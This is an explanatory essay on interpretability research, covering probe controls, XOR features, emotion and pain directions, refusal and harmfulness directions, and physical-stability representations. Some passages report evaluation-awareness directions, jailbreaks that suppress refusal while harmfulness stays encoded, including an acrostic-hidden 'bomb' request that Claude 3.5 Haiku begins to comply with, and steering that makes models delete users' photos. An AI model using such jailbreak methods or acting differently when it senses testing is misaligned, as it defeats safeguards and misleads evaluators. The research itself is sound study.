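An older worry about probes is that they might learn the task themselves instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check that is still widely used. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict it. A probe can do this only by memorising which word has which label, so its accuracy measures its capacity to memorise. "Selectivity" is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

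They tested it on parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Adding the hidden layer raised accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points and made the result much harder to interpret.

Selectivity also depends on how easily a probe can tell from the activations which word the model is reading, so it doesn't measure the probe alone. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second but clearly lower selectivity, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection, that assigning labels at random doesn't guarantee that the representation lacks the information needed to predict them.

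A bigger problem is that high selectivity doesn't show whether a concept has its own feature or is a bundle of several. A probe can add up the features for a lion, a person and missing glass with three weights and no memorisation, so a bundle can be highly selective too. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target. That is right if "encodes" means that the information is present and easy to read, but the information could still be spread across several features.

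A control aimed at a particular confound is more useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning can be successfully transplanted into another run. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama and 0.263 on Qwen, so they use information besides position.

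### The prompt behind the direction

The contrast prompts are also a source of nuisances, and researchers often don't vary them. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions for evaluation awareness, a model's sense that someone is testing it. Such a direction is usually the difference in mean activations between prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use, but there are many ways to announce a test.

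Noël wrote six framings for tests and six for ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same task text inside each. Directions computed from the same pair of framings on different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings. If the models have a general feature for being tested, it is presumably in that common part, along with anything else that all the test framings share.

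The near-perfect agreement within a pair is weak evidence that the model represents the concept. Because the task text is the same on both sides, subtraction cancels most of it and leaves the difference in wording. A single task is nearly enough to measure that difference, and more tasks would only measure it more precisely.

This affects published conclusions. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that evaluation awareness rises with model size, while Manek (2026) found a relationship of the opposite sign. On four Qwen models, Noël got positive correlations with size from 21 pairs of framings and negative ones from 15, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Averaging over about nine pairs might make a comparison reliable, but only if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest. (Chaudhary and colleagues'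 own trend did survive the one correction that Noël could apply to it.)

The test set was flawed too, because its "testing" examples are multiple-choice questions and its "deployment" examples are real user requests. A classifier that only counts words can separate them with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also built directions from scrambled labels, which carried no information about testing. On four models, these directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Each score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, so even a meaningless direction has dozens of chances to score well.

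A direction from one pair of prompts is therefore a poor way to find a model's representation of being tested, although the model may still have one. Researchers build directions for refusal and truthfulness in the same way.

### The XOR problem

Even if a probe reads exactly the right combination of ingredients, the network may not use that combination.

The exclusive or (XOR) of two features, written $a \oplus b$, is true when exactly one of them is true. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ can compute it, so a linear probe can read it only if the activations contain more than a sum of the two separate features. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), Sam Marks tested Rohin Shah's suggestion that linear probes can often read XORs from language models' activations, and expected to refute it. Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B statements about where cities are, some with "not"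 in them, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Linear probes read the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" almost perfectly, though the model has no obvious use for it, and they did the same for other odd pairs of features.

The result wasn't just a side effect of the probes having thousands of numbers to work with. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probes were at most 75% accurate. A probe can reach 75% by detecting "at least one of the two", which is right in three of the four cases.

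This undermines a natural argument for an own feature. No weighted sum of hazard, closeness and missing protection classifies every graded scene correctly, so a linear probe that managed it would seem to have found a danger feature. But if the network also encodes XORs, a probe can build other combinations from them:

$$a \text{ and } b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a + b - a \oplus b\right)$$

A probe could read "lion and person together" perfectly from a network's activations even if the network never uses that information. The probe's success would show that the activations contain some mixture of the lion and person features, beyond the separate features, but it wouldn't establish that the network has a concept of danger.

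If a model represents $a \oplus b$ as well as $a$ and $b$, it is also puzzling that probes ever work on new data. Say we train a probe for $a$ on examples in which $b$ is always false. On those examples $a$ and $a \oplus b$ are identical, so if both are equally prominent, the probe will give them equal weight. When $b$ becomes true, $a \oplus b$ flips. An example with $a$ true now scores $1 + 0$ and one with $a$ false scores $0 + 1$, so the probe can't distinguish them. Any feature that stayed constant in training could cause this failure, and there are far too many such features to vary them all. Yet in practice probes often generalize reasonably well. Marks's truth probe worked when trained on Alice's statements and tested on Bob's, though it did worse when trained on plain statements and tested on negated ones.

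Shah replied that basic features are probably more prominent than their XORs, and that a modest difference is enough for a probe to generalize. Suppose $a$ has twice the length of $a \oplus b$ in the activations. The difference in means weights them 2 to 1, so in training, where $b$ is false, examples score $4 + 1 = 5$ when $a$ is true and 0 when it is false, with a threshold of 2.5. When $b$ becomes true, the scores are 4 and 1, and the threshold still classifies every example correctly, though noise will cause more errors because the separation shrinks from 5 to 3. Marks's own plots fit this, since the XOR was visible only along minor directions of variation.

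Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, later found a similar asymmetry in a toy network trained to compute "and" for every pair of 100 inputs. Because each neuron took part in many computations at once, a linear readout could recover any logical function of two inputs, with some error. Reading an XOR took much larger weights than reading a single input, up to 13.3 compared with 4 in the worked example. Most probes are trained with a penalty on large weights, which will tend to favour reading the single input.

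It is less clear why the XORs are there. Some may be useful. For example, adding "not" flips whether a statement is true, so the truth of a negated statement is an XOR. Another suggestion, from the comments on Marks's post, was that a network computes $a$ slightly differently when $b$ is present because the two computations share parts of the network, and that a probe can detect the difference. The effect may be weaker in other models. One commenter got only 75% accuracy on a similar XOR in a different model, and another found that the small Pythia-70m beat 75% only in its last layer at one point in training.

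Networks also learn features that are irrelevant to their immediate output. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained a small model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes could decode the state even of squares that had no effect on the next legal moves, though less accurately than that of other squares. Rofin and colleagues traced this to two causes. Later positions can use what the model computes at earlier ones, and the model applies the same weights at every position, so a feature needed at one position also appears at others. A decodable feature that is useless at one point in a text may therefore be useful elsewhere, and testing whether the model uses it requires intervening on the activations.

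## Fear, danger and pain tested against their correlates

Researchers can learn a good deal from controlled contrasts between texts, even without intervening on the model's activations. They can change the concept and keep its usual correlates, for example by describing a broken arm and adding that it doesn't hurt. They can also change a correlate while the concept stays absent, for example by adding anger to a sentence that doesn't involve pain. A pain feature's activation should drop sharply when the text says the arm doesn't hurt and barely change when anger is added.

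Danger can't change while all its ingredients stay fixed, so the best available test is to change one small ingredient, such as whether a lion is behind glass, and check whether the effect of that change depends on the other ingredients.

### Fear and the size of a dose

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) derives directions for fear and 170 other emotions from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character feels it, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the activations over each story, starting at the 50th token so that the emotion had time to become clear, and then over all the stories for that emotion. They then subtracted the average across emotions, which gave one vector per emotion.

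Some of these vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the team ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the perpendicular directions $u_i$ along which those activations vary most, taking enough of them to cover half the variance. They then removed these directions from each emotion vector $v$:

$$\hat{v} = v - \sum_i (u_i \cdot v)\,u_i$$

The main findings were the same without this step, which removes whatever varies a lot in neutral text. Severity and unpleasantness presumably vary little there, so they can remain in the fear vector.

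A good part of the fear vector represents unpleasant, intense states in general. The main axis of variation among the emotion vectors runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. It accounts for 26% of the variance and correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. A second axis accounts for 15% of the variance and correlates at 0.66 with ratings of their intensity.

The most careful test changes only how many milligrams of Tylenol (paracetamol) a user says they took for back pain. Researchers read the model's activations just before its reply. According to Anthropic's summary, the "afraid" vector activates more strongly as the dose becomes life-threatening, while "calm" decreases. A second version compares two prompts that differ in a single digit, 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg. In both, the user feels great, has no more pain and wants help getting more pills. Early layers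 show no clear difference at that digit. In later layers, the "terrified" vector is higher for the larger dose, even on the user's cheerful words, and the gap is widest where the reply begins.

This rules out wording. Both prompts mention pain and pills in the same sentences, so neither the topic nor the vocabulary can cause the difference. The delay also suggests that the network has to combine the number with the drug before the vector responds. (The Tylenol prompts alone don't rule out a response to large quantities as such. That would take a prompt in which a larger number is safer.)

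But a larger overdose is more frightening, more medically urgent and more severe, and it also makes an alarmed reply more likely. Scores on the emotion vectors just before the reply correlate at 0.87 with the reply's emotional tone, so a high "afraid" score there may partly reflect the worried answer the model is about to write.

Another of the team's tests helps separate fear from medical risk and, to some extent, from severity. The team wrote twelve prompts that imply an emotion without naming it, and each emotion's vector generally responded most to its own prompt. The "afraid" prompt is about a break-in and doesn't mention medicine, while the "sad" one is about a dog's death, which is serious but not frightening. However, these prompts differ in almost every word, whereas the dose test controls the wording but lets severity vary. A small edit that turns fear into a different but equally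 severe emotion would vary the emotion while controlling both wording and severity.

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested negation, a contrast of the broken-arm type. At the emotion word itself, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion produce similar activations in early layers. By the late layers, the activation for the negated version has dropped to near zero, so the vectors don't just detect emotion words.

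A different probe in the same study failed. The team trained it to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, even when the character hid the emotion or talked about something else. It was right on 39% to 83% of held-out dialogues, depending on the scenario, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and the team suspects that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

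The emotion vectors from the stories affect the model's choices. The team asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then added an emotion vector to the activations on the words for half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen over another half the time would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the more positively a vector's activation had correlated with the model's preferences before steering, the more adding it tended to raise the scores (r = 0.85).

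These 35 vectors clearly affect what the model prefers, but they may do so only through how pleasant or unpleasant they are, since that alone could produce an equally high correlation.

### Pain and its neighbours

In text, pain comes with injuries, crying, fear and low moods, and it has no clear opposite to subtract. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, a study first released in September and revised in October, designed their dataset around this problem. It has 200 sentences in ten categories. Five describe pain: physical, psychological (such as grief), social (such as humiliation), moral (having to act against one's values) and cognitive (prolonged confusion or failure). The other five are controls, most of which share one property with pain:

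- fear, which has a threat but no harm
- anger and disgust, which are unpleasant but not painful
- bad states of the world, such as decay or taxes
- bodily sensations that don't hurt, such as a weighted blanket
- neutral statements

The team wrote two versions of the sentences, one with rigid templates, in which only a word or two changes between categories, and one in natural language. They ended each sentence with "I feel:" and took the difference in means between the pain sentences and all the controls together. Then they removed the main directions of variation among the controls, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did with neutral text. They did this for 25 open models from five families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

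The natural-language direction separated pain from the controls in every model, with an AUROC between 0.91 and 1.00 on held-out sentences. Separation alone is an easy test to pass, though. The team got 0.84 to 0.88 from static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector and don't represent how words combine.

The overlap with fear and other negative emotions is more informative, but it depends heavily on what one subtracts. The table gives average cosines.

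| What the directions are measured against | Pain and fear | Pain and negative emotion | Pain from templates and from natural language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain against all controls, the others against neutral text | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| All against the pooled controls | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| All against neutral text | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

The numbers in the first two rows are low largely because the pooled controls contain the fear and anger sentences. Measured against neutral text, pain is closer to negative emotion than fear is (0.66). These averages imply that about 60% of the pain direction's squared length lies in the space spanned by fear and negative emotion. The other 40% is partly signal, since two differently written datasets still agree fairly well after the subtraction. Tagliabue and colleagues are right that something distinct remains, but a monitor that used the unsubtracted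 direction would mostly measure general negativity.

A separate set of 100 "numb" sentences, which describe normally painful situations but state that the person feels no pain, tests whether the remainder is injury. On a standardised scale, pain sentences score about +0.7 to +0.9 and numb sentences score between −0.4 and +0.3. In all 25 models, the numb sentences score below the pain sentences and above the other controls.

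The team calls injury a minor confound, which seems too mild. They standardised the scores on equal numbers of pain and control sentences, so the controls must average around −0.8. An injury without pain therefore raises the score by roughly a quarter to two-thirds of the distance between controls and pain, which is as large as many of the nuisance shifts Klein measured. Some of this increase may come from pain vocabulary, because a sentence has to mention pain to deny it. The models mostly complete the numb sentences with "nothing", yet they still give "pain" about 50 times the probability it has after ordinary controls. The effect shrinks when the team averages over all tokens instead of reading the last one. They suggest that the model has not fully processed the negation by the last token.

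Sadness also overlaps, with a cosine of 0.38, the largest among the other emotions after the subtraction. The control set included fear, anger, bad news and harmless sensations, and the subtraction removed their overlap about as well as a subtraction can. Sadness and injury still overlap, probably because they were not in the control set. Adding them would presumably lower their cosines, but it would not show whether the network itself keeps them apart.

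The team also looked for pain in the sparse autoencoder dictionaries for three of the models. None of the 110 entries that responded most consistently to the team's contrasts reliably tracked pain. Seven entries had labels mentioning pain, but only one of these activated at all, in one or two of 15 contrasts. The team considers the possibility that these models have no distinctive representation of pain and draw on a bundle of other representations. Another possibility it considers is that the dictionaries split pain up by source, such as burns or scoldings.

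### Whose pain

The study defines pain as belonging to whoever has it. Tagliabue and colleagues tested this with 420 short conversations. In some, the user insults, rejects or gaslights the model. In others, the user is suffering, and the rest are neutral. The score is the average of the directions from the two datasets, standardised within each model.

| Direction | Harm aimed at the model | User suffering | Neutral |
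|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 | −0.74 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 | −0.79 |

In all 25 models, the pain score was higher for harm to the model than for the user's suffering. Fear and negative emotion scores were higher for the user's suffering, so the pain direction can't simply be the direction for either of them. Threats to shut the model down scored +0.70 on fear and only +0.23 on pain, as expected if a threat signals future harm but doesn't inflict it.

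Users with migraines, broken arms and kidney stones had the lowest pain score of all 21 categories, −1.43, lower even than small talk. If the direction represented pain in general, this category should have scored high, so the interpretation depends heavily on its "self" part.

Several checks support this interpretation. Word embeddings also rank physical pain near the bottom, but they don't reproduce the large gap between harm to the model and user suffering. Kind remarks addressed to the model score −0.03, so addressing the model isn't enough to produce a high score. Changing the target of insults from the model to the user ("You're an idiot" becomes "I'm an idiot") lowers the pain score by about 0.4 to 0.5, but the fear score by only about 0.2.

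The "self" appears to be whoever speaks next. The gap was almost as large when the roles were swapped, so that the assistant said the cruel lines and the user was about to answer. It also remained when the listener was a nurse, Marie Curie or a talking teapot. This fits Sofroniew and colleagues' finding that Claude has nearly perpendicular vectors for the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion, and that neither is tied to the Assistant character.

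The study does not control for one plausible ingredient, low self-worth. The harm aimed at the model is mostly hostility, rejection and blame. The natural-language direction promotes words such as "worthless", "shame" and "rejected". When the team added it to the activations on neutral prompts, the models called themselves failures and hardly mentioned their bodies. A "hurt by rejection" feature would explain these results, and the kidney stone result, at least as well as a pain feature.

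### Pain, sadness and fear as steering vectors

If the pain direction represents something that the directions for related concepts don't, adding it to a model's activations should have different effects from adding those directions. Tagliabue and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 models that they had fine-tuned to stop denying that they have inner states. The model had to press one of two buttons with stated consequences. The table shows how often it chose the harmful one, in the 32-billion-parameter model unless noted. All the added vectors had the same length.

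| Harmful choice, and the alternative | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| The same, 72-billion model | 0% | 11% | 22% | 54% | 51% |
| Delete its own weights, or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
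| Delete the user's photos, or their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |

In the smaller model, the fear vector has about as little effect as a random vector, so unpleasantness alone doesn't produce these choices. The difference between pain and random vectors is well supported for buttons that promise nothing in return. In each of four such comparisons, at most five of 100 additional random vectors matched pain's effect. But when the harmful button also promised relief from pain, 22 of the 100 matched or exceeded it.

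Sadness is a different matter. If the alternative is to do nothing, it has much of the effect of pain, and in the larger model all of it. The two come apart when the alternative is a harmless action such as turning on a lamp. One might suspect that the sadness vector works only through its overlap with pain. But with a cosine of 0.38 it contains less than half a dose of the pain direction, and half a dose of pain left most choices close to those of the unsteered model. Sadness probably has an effect of its own that leads to the same button. (The cosine is an average over all 25 models, so this is only a rough argument.)

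It is unclear whether the effect has much to do with pain. When a button relieved pain with no downside, steered models pressed it 56% of the time, compared with 86% for unsteered models. When asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful button in both answers on 52% of prompts. The vector seems to push the model towards the harmful option regardless of the question. The team therefore describes the effect as disrupted harm avoidance, and found no sign of relief-seeking.

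The direction also did not have this effect at its natural strength. In 140 hostile conversations of the kind that raise the pain score, the unsteered model made 560 first choices and never chose the harmful button.

### Harmful words and harmful requests

Chat models offer a good natural experiment on danger because developers train them to refuse dangerous requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, will write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia, but it refuses to write one for cleaning with both, since the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Neither chemical alone triggers the refusal, so the model must combine the two somewhere.

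Tracing the connections between the model's features shows roughly how it combines them. In a request for instructions to make a bomb, "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These combine with "make" to activate features for making a bomb, then features for dangerous requests, and finally general features that respond to many kinds of harmful request and promote a refusal. The specific harm features are active mostly in ordinary text, and the general ones mostly in conversations with an assistant. Dictionaries trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. The model therefore seems to learn about particular harms first and then, during fine-tuning, to connect them to a general feature.

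This is the best evidence so far for a harm-related feature that the network builds out of ingredients and then uses. The same work also describes a case where the combining step fails. If a user hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of a sentence's words and asks for instructions, Haiku works out the letters separately but doesn't combine them internally. It starts to comply, and recognises the request as harmful only after writing the word out.

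A general feature with many specific inputs can still respond to the wrong ones. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes a prompt about hugging for which a "sexual content" feature had the most influence on whether the model refused. To find out how far refusal depends on words in general, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, used a crossed design, which combines every prompt with every word. They took 96 prompts and 24 word pairs, each with a harm word and a neutral word of the same length, such as "bomb" and "garden". They appended each word to each prompt and read the activations just before the reply. The harm version minus the neutral version gives a shift $D_{pw}$ for prompt $p$ and word $w$, which splits into four parts:

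$$D_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average shift over all combinations, $A_p$ is a prompt's average shift minus $\mu$, and $B_w$ is a word's average shift minus $\mu$. The interaction $I_{pw}$ is the remainder, which is specific to that word in that prompt. Suppose there are two prompts and two words, and each shift is a single number. If both words shift both prompts by 1, then $\mu$ is 1 and every other term is zero. If "bomb" shifts only one of the prompts by 1 and "illegal" shifts only the other, then $\mu$ is 0.5. Each prompt and each word also averages 0.5, so $A_p$ and $B_w$ are zero and the interaction is +0.5 or −0.5 for every combination. The interaction is small for a bundle and large for a feature that depends on the combination.

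On Qwen3.5-4B, the model used to develop the method, the shared part accounted for 30% of the squared length of the shifts, the prompts for 32%, the words for 15%, and the interaction between prompts and words for the remaining 23% or so. For 21 of the 24 words, the average shift pointed nearly the same way as $\mu$, with a cosine of 0.82 to 0.96.

Harm words appended to unrelated requests push the model in much the same direction whatever the user is asking for. This looks like a response to vocabulary, but the model may have misread the requests. In a related test, 98.6% of refusals treated the appended word as part of what the user wanted, and a request that really involved bombs could be harmful.

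Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that eight models had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed refusals by at most 2 points. Because the synonym kept the meaning of the request, part of the refusal depended on wording alone.

Still, the direction captures more than the sum of separate word effects. Using prompts and words not used to compute it, the team subtracted the average effect of each prompt and each word from both the shift along the direction and the change in refusal. The remainders had a rank correlation of 0.65, which separate word and prompt effects can't produce. At the harm word, most of the difference was specific to that word and barely predicted refusal, so the network apparently computes the part shared across words later.

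It computes something closer to "I should refuse this" than to danger. Sexual terms, slurs and terms for violent crime shift the most of any words in the vocabulary. "Bomb" was at the 97th percentile on one set of prompts but only at the 70th on another. Appending "poetic" or "whimsical" reduced refusals, even for harmful requests.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a direction computed by comparing refused harmful prompts with accepted harmless ones could represent either harmfulness or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two using harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

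The clustering depended on which token they examined. At the last token of the user's instruction, accepted harmful requests clustered with the other harmful ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers, they clustered with the other accepted requests. Refused harmless requests switched in the same way, from the harmless cluster to the refused one. In a talk on the work, Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness direction from the earlier position and the refusal direction had a cosine of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

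Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so we can't use refusals to distinguish the two. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models (2026)* reports the same problem for a larger set of directions. Steering along any refusal-related direction gave nearly the same trade-off between proper and excessive refusals, although the underlying sparse-autoencoder features consisted of a small shared core and a long tail specific to styles and topics.

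Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the question. After an instruction, such as one to make a cake, they asked whether the request could cause harm, and the model could answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

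The bomb result makes the refusal direction harder to interpret, because a direction that only made the model decline should not change its verdict on a bomb. A reader of the blog version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* made a related point, that answering "No" is not the same as refusing to answer. The team replied that the direction may promote words with a refusing sense. That explanation does not fit the harmfulness direction well, since it changed the answer in opposite ways depending on its sign, and "Certainly" is hardly a word of refusal. It is less certain that the refusal direction represents refusal as a concept.

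The team also found that some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal high. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also barely changed the harmfulness signal. If that signal only predicted the model's own refusals, it would have changed in both cases.

Harmfulness may itself be several concepts. According to the blog version, the harmfulness direction varies more across risk categories than the refusal direction does. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing (2025)*, by contrast, reports that probes for different kinds of harm lie almost along a single line, which captures at least 95% of their squared length at all layers but one. A general harm feature would produce a common direction, but probes that share their harmless examples will also tend to align, whatever the model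 represents.

One can also remove the best direction and check whether a new probe can still detect the concept. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams (2026)* did this for four instruction-tuned models. With activations averaged over raw text, the new probe's mean AUROC was 0.598, and it was close to chance in two of the models. With activations from the last token of a chat prompt, the mean was still 0.780. Harmful intent therefore looks nearly one-dimensional in the raw-text averages but clearly not in the chat prompts, which are closer to how people use these models.

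## Physical stability in networks and in the brain

The positions and masses of the blocks in a stack determine whether it will stand, whereas no formula determines whether a sentence describes pain. Researchers can therefore label any number of scenes correctly, and can build towers that look about to fall but don't. Like danger, stability is a derived concept, because it depends on how the positions of all the blocks combine.

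### Local and global stability

A tower is globally stable if it stands. According to *ShapeStacks* (Groth, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018), a tower with one block per level stands if and only if, at every contact between two blocks, the centre of mass of everything above the contact lies over the area where the two blocks touch. A tower is locally stable if every block would pass this test with nothing on top of it.

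Suppose three equal blocks, each 10 cm wide, are stacked and can shift only left or right. The bottom block is centred at 0, so its edges are at −5 and 5 cm. A middle block centred at 6 cm would tip off if nothing were on top of it. With the top block centred at 2 cm, the centre of mass of the upper two is (6 + 2)/2 = 4 cm, which is over the bottom block, so the tower stands. A staircase with centres at 0, 4 and 8 cm falls, even though each block's centre is over the block below it, because the upper two together are centred at 6 cm, beyond the bottom block's edge.

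| Tower | Block centres, bottom to top | Middle block alone | Upper two together | Locally stable? | Globally stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterbalanced | 0, 6, 2 cm | 6 cm | 4 cm | no | yes |
| Staircase | 0, 4, 8 cm | 4 cm | 6 cm | yes | no |

Let $a$ be the shift of the middle block relative to the bottom one, and $b$ the shift of the top block relative to the middle one. Local stability requires $|a| \le 5$ and $|b| \le 5$. Global stability replaces the first condition with $|a + b/2| \le 5$, so shifts in opposite directions partly cancel. A network that only added up the sizes of the shifts would rate the tower that falls as more stable, because its shifts total 8 cm, compared with 10 cm for the tower that stands.

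### Training with a misleading cue

In *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes* (2019), Fuchs, Groth and colleagues tested which kind of stability a network learns. They built 4,000 scenes in four categories, one for each combination of local and global stability. The two agree in the "easy" scenes and conflict in the "hard" ones. The team trained Inception-v4, an image classifier that was then the best network for this task, to predict whether each tower would stand.

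The network was 96% accurate when trained on all four categories, with errors on 2% of easy scenes and 6% of hard ones. When trained only on easy scenes, it averaged 82% over all four categories and 66% on the hard ones. A network that had learned local stability would get every hard scene wrong, so this one had learned something closer to the right rule, or to another correlate such as how far the whole tower leans.

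Trained only on hard scenes, the network averaged 51%. Fuchs and colleagues compare this to random guessing and conclude that conflicting cues make the task much harder. But the network may instead have learned that a badly placed block means the tower stands, which is always true in hard scenes. A network using this rule would get all the hard scenes right and all the easy ones wrong, which also averages 50%.

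The team then tried to change what the network used. They attached a small second network, the stethoscope, to its last layer before the output, and trained the stethoscope to predict a second label. The main network's training objective became

$$L = L_{\text{global}} + \lambda L_{\text{second}}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the stethoscope is an ordinary probe. A positive $\lambda$ trains the main network to make the second label easier to read, and a negative $\lambda$ trains it to make that label harder to read.

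Suppressing local stability in the network trained on easy scenes raised its accuracy on hard ones from 66% to 88%, with little loss on easy ones. Promoting local stability made the bias worse. In the network trained on hard scenes, promoting a different label, the contact at which the tower fails, raised average accuracy from 51% to 90%. This label presumably helps because the backwards rule can't predict where a staircase will break.

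Suppression has the same limitation as Klein's repairs, because someone must first identify the misleading cue. The stethoscope also needed local labels for hard scenes, although the main network never trained on those scenes' global labels.

After suppression, the team froze the main network and kept training the stethoscope. The stethoscope then recovered local stability as well as it did from a network without suppression, so the cue could still be decoded even though the main network relied on it much less.

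### Why transfer between scenes is stronger evidence

High accuracy on difficult towers doesn't guarantee that a network has a general concept of stability. In an early example, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2016) trained image networks on 200,000 pictures of four-block towers for *A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks*. The networks were at least 93% accurate even on towers balanced so precariously that people consistently expected them to fall, but they performed at chance on three-block towers.

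A probe that relies entirely on a visual cue can stay accurate on new images of block towers, but on photographs of people it will be right only as often as the cue agrees with stability there. The probe will transfer only if the cue correlates with stability in the same direction in both kinds of scene and the network encodes the cue in much the same way in both. Few cues meet both conditions, and some, such as offsets between blocks, don't occur in photographs of people.

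Some correlates do carry over, though, since unstable scenes of many kinds are more alarming than stable ones and more likely to change soon. A good transfer test therefore also needs scenes that have these properties but don't involve physical instability.

### Stability in the brain

Pramod, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain*, ran such a test on people and on image networks. They used photographs of objects in stable or unstable positions, people in stable or unstable positions, and people who were safe or in peril from an animal, with 14 images per condition. They chose images whose stability a classifier could not determine from an early layer of an image network, which reduces the role of simple visual differences.

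Thirteen people viewed the images in a brain scanner and watched for repeats, without being asked about stability. For each brain region, the team compared patterns of activity across voxels, the small volumes that a scanner measures. If a region encodes stability, its pattern for stable objects in one half of the scans should correlate better with its pattern for stable objects in the other half than with its pattern for unstable objects. In the transfer test, which makes the same comparison between scenarios, the pattern for unstable objects should resemble the pattern for unstable people more than the pattern for stable people.

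For the networks, the team trained a linear classifier to decode physical stability from the features of ResNet-50, a network trained to name objects in photographs. The table shows where stability could be decoded.

| System | Objects | People | Between objects and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75% | 71% | near chance |
| Primary visual cortex and lateral occipital complex | yes | no | no |
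| Ventral temporal cortex, which supports object recognition | yes | yes | no |
| Frontal and parietal "physics network" | yes | yes | yes |

ResNet-50 was also 60% accurate on block towers, and again this did not transfer. A second network, VGG-16, gave similar results. The brain's physics network consists of regions that are more active when people judge where a tower will fall than when they judge whether it has more blue or yellow blocks.

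The patterns in the physics network did not carry over to the animal scenes, so they don't just represent peril or the likelihood that something will move. A separate rating task also counts against attention as an explanation, because people found the unstable or perilous images more interesting by similar amounts in all three scenarios.

Pramod and colleagues infer that the brain judges stability by simulating what will happen next, and that recognising visual patterns isn't enough. They also found that the physics network responded more strongly on average to unstable scenes than to stable ones, which would be expected if there is more to simulate when something is about to fall. But a region that responded more strongly to instability without simulating anything would show the same difference, so the evidence for simulation is weaker than the evidence for a common representation.

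The comparison with networks is also uneven, because ResNet-50 had never learned to judge stability. The team leaves open whether a network trained on many natural examples of stability would generalise. With so few images, a weak transfer effect could have gone undetected.

*A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex* (Bougou, Pramod and colleagues, 2026), a later study by part of the same group, recorded from individual neurons in two people with paralysis. Their electrodes were in the superior parietal lobule, a region implicated in physical reasoning. In one participant, a decoder that had learned to distinguish trials about where a tower would fall from trials about its colours then distinguished videos of physical events from videos of social ones with up to 92% accuracy. This shows a common signal for thinking about physics, but not one for stability, because the decoder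 never had to distinguish stable towers from unstable ones.

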